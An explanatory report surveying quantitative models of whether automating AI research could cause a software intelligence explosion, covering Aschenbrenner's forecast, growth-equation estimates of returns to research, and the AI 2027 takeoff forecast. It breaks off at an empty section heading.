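# Quantitative models of whether automating AI research produces a software intelligence explosion

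## The claim of a decade's algorithmic progress in a year, and the equation used to test it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems improving AI software, without additional chips. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, split the modern version into two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective workforce in AI research by doing more of the work and doing it faster. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Better chips could drive a similar loop, but they take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved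 model in its own research almost immediately.

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on a few quantities that people can try to measure. Since 2025, several groups have built mathematical models around these quantities, and the models can be used to test a specific forecast from 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the second, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he forecast that automated AI researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, means improvement from better algorithms, data and techniques at constant computing power. He put a decade of this progress at five or more orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Five OOMs in a year would let a company do with its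 existing chips what would have required 100,000 times as many chips a year earlier.

Aschenbrenner's forecast starts with an estimate of how many human researchers AI could match. He expected fleets of tens of millions of chips by 2027, counted as Nvidia A100s at about a dollar an hour each. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so the fleet could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that matches the output of about 200 million people working day and night. Half the chips would go to experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million people. A leading lab at the time had a few hundred researchers and engineers. He also expected the AI copies to run at ten and then a hundred times human speed before long. He estimated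 that research effort would increase about a millionfold in total, and claimed only that this would make algorithmic progress ten times faster.

Aschenbrenner set the bar that low mainly because AI research needs computing power to test ideas, and a workforce a million times larger would have to share the same chips. In Situational Awareness, he ranks this as the most important bottleneck but argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the compute. He expects them to catch bugs before running anything, try ideas at small scale and extrapolate, and learn to predict results well enough to skip many experiments. Much of his argument depends on an informal poll of colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

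The counterargument Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Academic machine learning has at least tens of thousands of researchers but few chips, and it contributes little to frontier models, as one would expect if compute limited progress. Aschenbrenner replied that strong academics number only in the thousands, that most of them had been working on things other than language models, and that they lack the labs' accumulated know-how. He also cited a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling ahead. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the groups being compared differ in more than compute.

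He also conceded that the last tenth of a researcher's job might resist automation, so he allowed for a gradual speedup, with work going 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least three times faster a year later, and ten times faster only in 2028 or 2029. And he accepted that software must have some ceiling, since another 25 orders of magnitude of progress would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd. But he saw no reason why another five orders of magnitude would be out of reach, given that the past decade had brought about that many.

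### What an ordinary year of progress is worth

The tenfold figure assumes a trend of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, at which five OOMs would take ten years instead of the claimed one. If that trend is wrong, the claim requires a different acceleration.

Researchers usually measure the trend by training efficiency, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to produce a model of a given capability. Effective compute, the quantity in which Aschenbrenner counts his five OOMs, is a company's physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of its software. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is less than a quarter of an OOM a year, which is slow by later standards.

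Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a much higher rate for recent language models, with the compute needed for a given capability falling sixfold a year. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to measure how far capability rises with training compute alone. They attributed to algorithms any gain at the frontier that compute could not explain. Sixfold is 0.78 OOM, so achieving five OOMs in a year would require about a 6.4-fold acceleration instead of tenfold. The uncertainty is large, because the slope rests on twelve models and the estimates from the three families range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

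A higher trend also means that "a decade in a year" and "five OOMs in a year", which Aschenbrenner treated as the same claim, are different. At sixfold a year, a decade of progress is nearly eight OOMs, so the first still requires a tenfold acceleration but the second requires less. The five-OOM claim is the better one to test because it stays the same when someone revises the trend.

The estimates vary widely partly because they cover different things. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained year-by-year combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They credited a 12-fold gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to models, or about 44-fold combined over six years, which is hardly faster than progress in image classifiers. But they looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and much recent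 progress came from later stages. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

Patel and Han worked with training runs of at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, and some algorithms help only in large models. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how such algorithms can exaggerate the trend. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025, and finds that the old algorithms would have needed about three times the compute of the new ones to match it. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. The smaller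 number is the relevant one for an explosion on fixed chips. Davidson thinks the correction is minor, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and he suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this kind of calculation.

| Source of the trend | Yearly gain | OOMs a year | Acceleration needed for five OOMs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 | 21× |
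| Patel and Han, small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 0.27 | 18× |
| Situational Awareness, assumed trend | 3.2× | 0.5 | 10× |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 0.78 | 6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms at each date | 9× | 0.95 | 5.2× |
| Company rumours that Davidson mentions | 10× | 1.0 | 5× |

Evidence from inside the companies points towards the lower half of the table. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Aschenbrenner had attributed about half an OOM a year each to algorithms and compute, so if algorithms dominate, his trend for algorithmic progress is probably too low. However,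 Kaplan's statement is about algorithms' share of the growth and doesn't establish how fast they improved.

The number of automated researchers a company can run also depends directly on how little computation the finished model uses for each token, not on how efficiently it was trained. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a millionfold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That would multiply the raw quantity of thinking by 4,000, and the rest of the gain would have to come from its quality.

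### The equation

Most of the models share one equation, which economists know as a semi-endogenous growth law. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Davidson and Houlden for a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, writes it in two lines:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of software and dS/dt is its rate of improvement. R is research input, which combines labour L (thinking by people or machines) with experimental compute C, and a is a scaling constant. Each exponent stands for one of the arguments above. The labour weight α is the share of research input that comes from thinking. The parallel-work exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The difficulty exponent β sets how fast improvements become harder to find as software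 gets better.

Now automate the research. Labour becomes proportional to software, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips (Greenblatt's guess is a reminder of how much that step assumes). Compute stays constant. Put both into the equation, divide by S to get the growth rate, and the constants drop into the background:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα) · S^(−β) = S^(λα−β)

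One power of S pushes the growth rate up, because better software means more researchers, and the other drags it down, because the easy ideas have gone. Each time software doubles, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λα). Everything turns on whether λα is larger than β, and the standard way to express that is the ratio

r = λα/β

which goes by the name of returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is 1, a doubling of labour yields exactly one doubling of software, which doubles the labour again, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Above 1 each round yields more than the last one needed, so each doubling comes sooner. Below 1 each comes later.

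Five OOMs are 16.6 doublings. With λα held at 0.3, the time they take depends on β. If β is also 0.3, r is 1 and all 16.6 doublings take 16.6 times as long as the first. If β is 0.2, r is 1.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, and the total time is about 10 times that of the first doubling. If β is 0.4, r is 0.75 and the total is 30 times that of the first. When r is above 1, software becomes infinite in finite time under the bare equation, so modellers add effective limits, a level beyond which software cannot become more efficient.

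Aschenbrenner made a rough estimate of r without using the symbol. He put algorithmic progress at half an OOM a year, or two OOMs over four years, and thought research effort at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold, or one OOM, in that time. Two OOMs of progress from one OOM of effort gives r = 2, well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. But this leaves out the growth of compute, which he put at about half an OOM a year in an abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), the same rate as algorithms. When everything grows steadily, the equation requires β times the growth of software to equal λα times the growth of labour plus λ(1−α) times the growth of compute. If experiment compute grew as fast as total compute and cognitive labour makes up half of research input, his figures give an r of about 0.67, which is below the threshold. This second figure isn't a reliable estimate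 either, but it shows how much r depends on what counts as research input. Eth and Davidson (2025) examined the historical data more carefully.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back the loop, and the equation includes only some of them. It represents diminishing returns through λ and β. It also includes the dependence on compute, but the formula for R assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu test this assumption. The equation leaves out limits on data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months.

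### A bigger workforce, with and without feedback

Suppose first that automation increases research labour a hundredfold, just once, while compute stays fixed. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of 100^(λα). That is about fourfold at λα = 0.3, and it reaches the tenfold needed for a decade's progress in a year only at λα = 0.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts Greenblatt's own version of the equation, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55. With that exponent, the same increase in labour raises the pace nearly 13-fold.

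The pace of progress also depends on whether researchers become more numerous or faster. A hundred researchers working in parallel will try some of the same things, while one researcher thinking a hundred times as fast avoids that duplication and can build each idea on the result of the last. Forethought therefore also writes the equation with λ applied only to the number of researchers working in parallel. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in copies gives the fourfold pace above, while a hundredfold increase in speed gives a tenfold pace. α still applies to the increase in speed because the experiments themselves run no faster.

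Companies can trade parallel copies of a model for speed, but they lose some total throughput. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that they could replace k³ parallel copies with a single copy running k² times as fast. Under Forethought's second version of the equation, the swap helps only if λ is below two-thirds, and it barely helps at 0.6.

Aschenbrenner assumes that the research workforce grows by much more than a hundredfold. With a million times more effort, an exponent of only one-sixth is enough to make progress ten times faster, which is why he could call his forecast conservative. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They estimate that one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies employ thousands, so this would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

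A fast start does not guarantee five OOMs in a year, because β remains a drag on progress throughout. The next table starts from Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year and sets β equal to λα, so that r is 1. One column holds the workforce fixed after the initial jump, while the other lets it grow with the software.

| Workforce multiplied by | λα | Pace at the start | OOMs in the first year, workforce then frozen | OOMs in the first year, workforce growing with software |
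|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 4× | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10× | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 8× | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 63× | 4.5 | 32 |

The bottom row supports Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness that the chain reaction need not sustain itself, because a large enough one-time boost (a "level effect", in economists' terms) could yield many OOMs before diminishing returns caught up. On these numbers, a millionfold increase in labour yields nearly five OOMs with no feedback. But the row is unreliable, because its last cell gives 32 OOMs in a year, more than the 25 he himself dismissed as impossible. Something the equation leaves out, perhaps a ceiling on software or a harder limit from compute, must limit progress long before labour has grown a millionfold on the same chips.

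With a workforce 100 times as large, achieving a decade's progress in a year requires a high exponent or strong feedback, and in practice some of both. At λα = 0.5, progress is initially ten times as fast as before, and r need only stay at 1 to sustain that pace for the year. At λα = 0.3, progress is initially only four times as fast, so feedback must make up the difference, which requires an r of about 2.9. That requirement falls to about 1.4 if the starting rate is the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate.

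## Eth and Davidson's test of whether research returns outpace diminishing returns

Whatever the size of the first jump in the workforce, r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected evidence about its value from the history of software. They concluded that r has probably been above 1, and that a fixed stock of chips could lower it to anywhere between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody acts to prevent one, though they hesitated to give a number because readers might anchor on it.

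### From automated researchers to accelerating progress

Eth and Davidson start from ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that could replace any research employee who works remotely at a frontier AI company. A company with ASARA would soon have far more research labour than any company has now, because training a model takes much more computation than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. That number rises as models grow, because under the standard recipe a company that trains with 100 times the compute makes the model only ten times larger, so each copy needs only ten times the compute to run. They expected many millions of copies within a few years.

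The first ASARA might be very inefficient. If it needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson doubt that this would last long, because software efficiency already doubles about every six months (their midpoint between eight months for training language models and about four for running them). They guess that ASARA would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

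Eth and Davidson imagine one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. Two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks, the third takes five, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

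Eth and Davidson assume, for illustration, that the first doubling of software takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold (1.5 OOMs) in just under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and software improves by five OOMs in less than three months. Improving by five OOMs in exactly a year would require an r of about 1.07. These figures ignore duplicated work and the need for compute, which amounts to setting λα to 1. A smaller λα brings every case closer to steady exponential growth.

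Software could still improve by five orders of magnitude in a year with an r below 1. In a footnote, Eth and Davidson combine an r of 0.9 with a first doubling of three days and get 30 doublings in the first year. They offer this as evidence that a fizzle would be fairly mild, since they think AI capacity already doubles about six times a year when chips are included. But 30 doublings are nine orders of magnitude, all from software. The example depends on an initial speed-up of about 30-fold over their estimate of the present pace.

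Eth and Davidson also define doublings differently from Aschenbrenner. They count software as having doubled when an improvement adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. They guess that software doubles four times a year on this measure, compared with twice for training efficiency alone. If so, five orders of magnitude on their measure would correspond to only about 2.5 in training efficiency.

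### Whether training runs would hold up the loop

Training a frontier model can take months, so if every improvement required a new model, the feedback loop could run only a few times a year. Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements don't require a long training run, such as better prompts, short fine-tuning, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps). They also argue that training runs could get shorter. A company that made training 30 times as efficient could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

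If each training run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs is less than the length of the first run divided by (1 − k). With a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. A simple model by Davidson suggests that the delay would make the time from ASARA to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

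The sum shows only that the delay is finite. With a k of 0.9, the company completes eight runs in the first year. To gain five orders of magnitude in that time, each new model would need a more than fourfold gain from better software, beyond the efficiency gains used to shorten the runs. With a k of 0.75, the 20th run would last about six hours. Eth and Davidson accept that it might be impossible to keep r above 1 while shortening every run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress.

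### Estimating r from past progress

The estimates of r come mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out its method. They use the equation from the previous section with a single research input, I, in place of labour and compute:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of the technology and θ is a constant. As before, steady growth requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of I, so

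λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

The simplest estimate therefore divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives 0.27. Eth and Davidson do the same for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7%, which gives about 4. They warn that this second estimate is especially rough.

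This ratio includes all research input, whereas r, defined in the previous section as λα/β, includes only the part that comes from thinking. The two are equal if compute doesn't matter. If it does, and the chips are fixed, the historical ratio has to be multiplied by α to get r.

Steady growth makes the ratio easy to estimate, but makes λ and β almost impossible to separate. In the US data, research input and productivity rise so closely together that Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of observations are about as informative as three for separating the exponents. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research input, as measured, has no effect on productivity. For most software fields they have much less data, so they use Bayesian inference. They start with a broad range of possible values for the exponents and give more weight to those that fit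 the observed growth. This works with fewer observations than unknowns, but the answer then depends more on the starting assumptions.

Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from Epoch's work:

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Compute needed for a given strength | 0.8 |
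| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | Efficiency of solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Efficiency of solvers | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it uses deep learning, the method behind current AI, and because its measure of progress is computational efficiency. Epoch's 5th-to-95th-percentile range for r in computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. An r of 1.4 isn't unusual for a technology. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, though this is probably too high because it attributes gains from manufacturing experience to research.

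Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments based on judgement. The vision figure leaves out improvements made after the main stage of training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities, which could plausibly double it again. That gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They halve this to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips would be fixed, again without a calculation. Davidson and Houlden later settled on a median of 1.2 after making their own adjustments.

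### Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 1.069 to 3.212 for language models, and 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708 for the other two fields. Language models have the highest central estimate and the only interval entirely above 1, which matters because ASARA would most likely be built on them.

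Taken at face value, these numbers favour an explosion. But Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which uses the growth of OpenAI's own resources from 2022 to 2025 instead of a count of publications. They put the continuous growth rate of its research compute at 1.3 a year, that of its staff at 0.85, and that of software efficiency at 1.1 (about threefold a year). They guess that compute makes up two-thirds of research input, so α is one-third. The ratio is then

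1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is already slightly below 1, and with fixed chips only the third that comes from labour can grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which lowers the OpenAI figure to about 0.3 and the publication-based figures to between 0.4 and 0.63. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models still reaches 1, at its upper bound.

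The division by three depends on how research spending is counted. In a competitive market, compute's share of the budget should equal its share of research input. OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff, adds their equity and includes a broader range of research spending. The present split might not hold in a company where labour has suddenly become abundant. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute to some extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025) test this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

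The OpenAI ratio also depends on how fast software improves. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the ratio becomes about 1.6. Dividing it by three still gives only about 0.5.

### How Chan and colleagues get a tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the estimates without the compute correction. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. α is 1 when compute is left out, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β), or S^0.39. Each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one.

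For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from the sixfold yearly trend. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Nine doublings are only 2.7 OOMs. For the 16.6 doublings that make up five OOMs, the same formula gives

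4.5 × (1 − 0.76^16.6) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 18.6 months

The final 2.3 orders of magnitude take about six weeks. If software has no ceiling, the equation reaches infinity at 4.5/0.24 = 18.75 months, about six days after the fifth order of magnitude. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, since some problems must be solved in sequence and chip speed is limited. The result of 18.6 months is therefore trustworthy only if the equation still holds when software is doubling every two days.

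In the calculation, software improves by only 1.1 OOMs in the first 12 months after automation, because the early doublings take most of the time. Nearly all the rest of the five OOMs comes in the following six and a half months. However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any initial speed-up from the much larger workforce. Such a speed-up would shorten all these times in proportion, so even doubling the pace would bring five OOMs within about nine months.

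A more serious weakness is that the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while the historical data mainly reveal their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say the separate exponents can't be estimated well, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. The first four rows of the table keep Chan and colleagues' ratio and change only the size of the exponents. The last row keeps their exponents but assumes that thinking provides half of research input.

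| λα | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to five OOMs, first doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 25 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 35 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.39 | 94% | 49 months |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 124% | 54 years |

So the same r is compatible with five OOMs in a year and a half or in four years. The last row takes 54 years partly because it has no initial speed-up. With a hundredfold larger workforce and a λα of 0.7, the pace would jump 25-fold at the start and five OOMs would take a little over two years, even though progress would slow throughout.

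### What the historical estimates measure

All of these figures depend on a count of researchers. For the vision estimate, Epoch counted everyone who wrote a paper that touched on both computer vision and deep learning. Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead, on the view that productive researchers publish more. Neither count captures ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision.

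A count that leaves out neighbouring fields makes r too high or too low unless those fields grow at the same rate as the ones it includes. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow much faster when a field is new, because they start from a low base, which makes r look too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect the same of their OpenAI figures. Academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would reduce the measured growth of inputs and raise r.

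The published estimates measure output by AI training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run its models. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which the two improve at different rates. If an improvement makes a language model Z times smaller at the same performance, each copy costs Z times less to run, but training becomes Z² times cheaper because the smaller model also needs Z times less data. If all progress were of this type, the workforce would double only half as often as training efficiency, and an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7.

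Eth and Davidson think running efficiency and training efficiency have grown at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16 months. Some techniques, such as storing a model's numbers at lower precision, reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it. A company could also use better training to produce a more capable model instead of one that needs less compute. But r would then depend on how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues assume that research output rises in proportion to training efficiency.

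### Progress that depends on growing compute

The strongest evidence that the estimates are too high comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier Epoch estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that together these made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for the improvements they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

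Most of the missing progress appears only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's errors fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all innovations together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and the better balance, whose benefits depend on compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

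The extrapolation is long because the largest models had only 29 million parameters and the experiments took three days on eight older chips. Changing the measured difference between the two designs by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in every version.

This biases r because efficiency can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a company keeps training the same kind of modern transformer with more compute each year. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a simpler transformer. An estimate of r that uses the LSTM as its baseline therefore counts the effect of extra compute as a result of research.

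The size of the correction depends on how much compute a laboratory has when its stock of chips stops growing. The 22,000-fold gain is 4.3 OOMs. A laboratory stuck with small models throughout the period would have gained less than two OOMs from the same inventions. If the same proportion applies to the estimate of 1.9 for language models, r falls to about 0.9. A laboratory that had 2023's compute from the beginning would have gained 3.5 OOMs, which gives an r of about 1.5. Part of the shortfall from 4.3 OOMs is progress that Gundlach and colleagues could not account for. An AI company that froze its stock of chips now would be more like the second laboratory, because it could immediately use any new algorithm that works well at large scale.

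But it would have to find such algorithms first. Gundlach and colleagues note that these innovations can look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers might have to run expensive experiments to recognise them. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in compute may have made new easy ideas available that nobody had tried at that scale, which would stop happening if the number of chips were fixed.

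### Reasons r could be higher

Most estimates of software progress cover only pretraining. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements made after pretraining were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the gain from better training algorithms. If that is right, the growth rate of software progress is twice what most estimates assume, and r doubles.

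The models may also undervalue capability. Chan and colleagues observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case a smarter AI model adds more to research than its training efficiency suggests. Ho and Whitfill accept this but note that software has plausibly improved much more slowly when measured by intelligence instead of effective compute, which would lower r.

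ASARA might also need less compute for each discovery than people do, for the reasons Aschenbrenner gave. Eth and Davidson add evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from small runs to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, although this helps less if useful experiments must grow with the best models.

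These upward adjustments are about as large as the downward ones. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's publication-based estimates by three to account for fixed compute gives 0.4 to 0.63. Doubling them for enhancements after pretraining gives 0.8 to 1.3, and doubling them again for new capabilities gives 1.6 to 2.5. Whether r is above 1 depends on these two doublings, and nobody has measured either factor well.

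## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast and its research speed multipliers

The forecast behind AI 2027 measures progress in years of human work instead of doublings of software, which avoids most of these measurement problems. AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), explains why they think AI could improve that quickly. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help, and how many times faster AI would make the work. Their median estimates for humans alone add up to 118 years. With AI doing the research, they expect the same progress to take about one year on a fixed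 stock of chips.

### Four milestones

The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer. The company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as that engineer. People would still choose most of the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including the choice of experiments. This milestone is more demanding than Eth and Davidson's ASARA, which only has to be able to replace the staff.

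Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher is above the median one. If the best researcher's work is worth three times as much as the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times as much as the best researcher's. They define artificial superintelligence as AI with a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

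The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of software progress without AI's help that equal one week with it.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
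| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The forecast's starting date comes from the scenario. Lifland recalled in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### Turning human years into months

At a multiplier of 25, 19 years of human work would take nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. The true figure lies in between because the AI improves along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each human-only year of work completed, a gap of H years takes

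calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the two ends. For the 19-year gap this gives 0.30 years, and for the 95-year gap 0.16 years, both of which match the medians from their simulation. The four-year gap takes 0.40 years, or a median of 0.3 once the calculation includes the 15% chance that there is no gap at all. So the step that would take humans longest takes AI the least time.

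The ranges in the table are wide, but they should be wider because the simulation varies only the human-only times, not the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation. They give a 90% interval of 8 to 139 for one of their estimates of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier. If the true value were 8, and the next multiplier were lower in the same proportion, the 19-year gap would take 11 months. At 139, it would take less than three weeks.

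They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Four gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap. Three gave a year for the second, about three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, even though they thought humans would need only 11.5 years for it, so they must have expected AI to speed up the work much less.

### What a human-only year is worth

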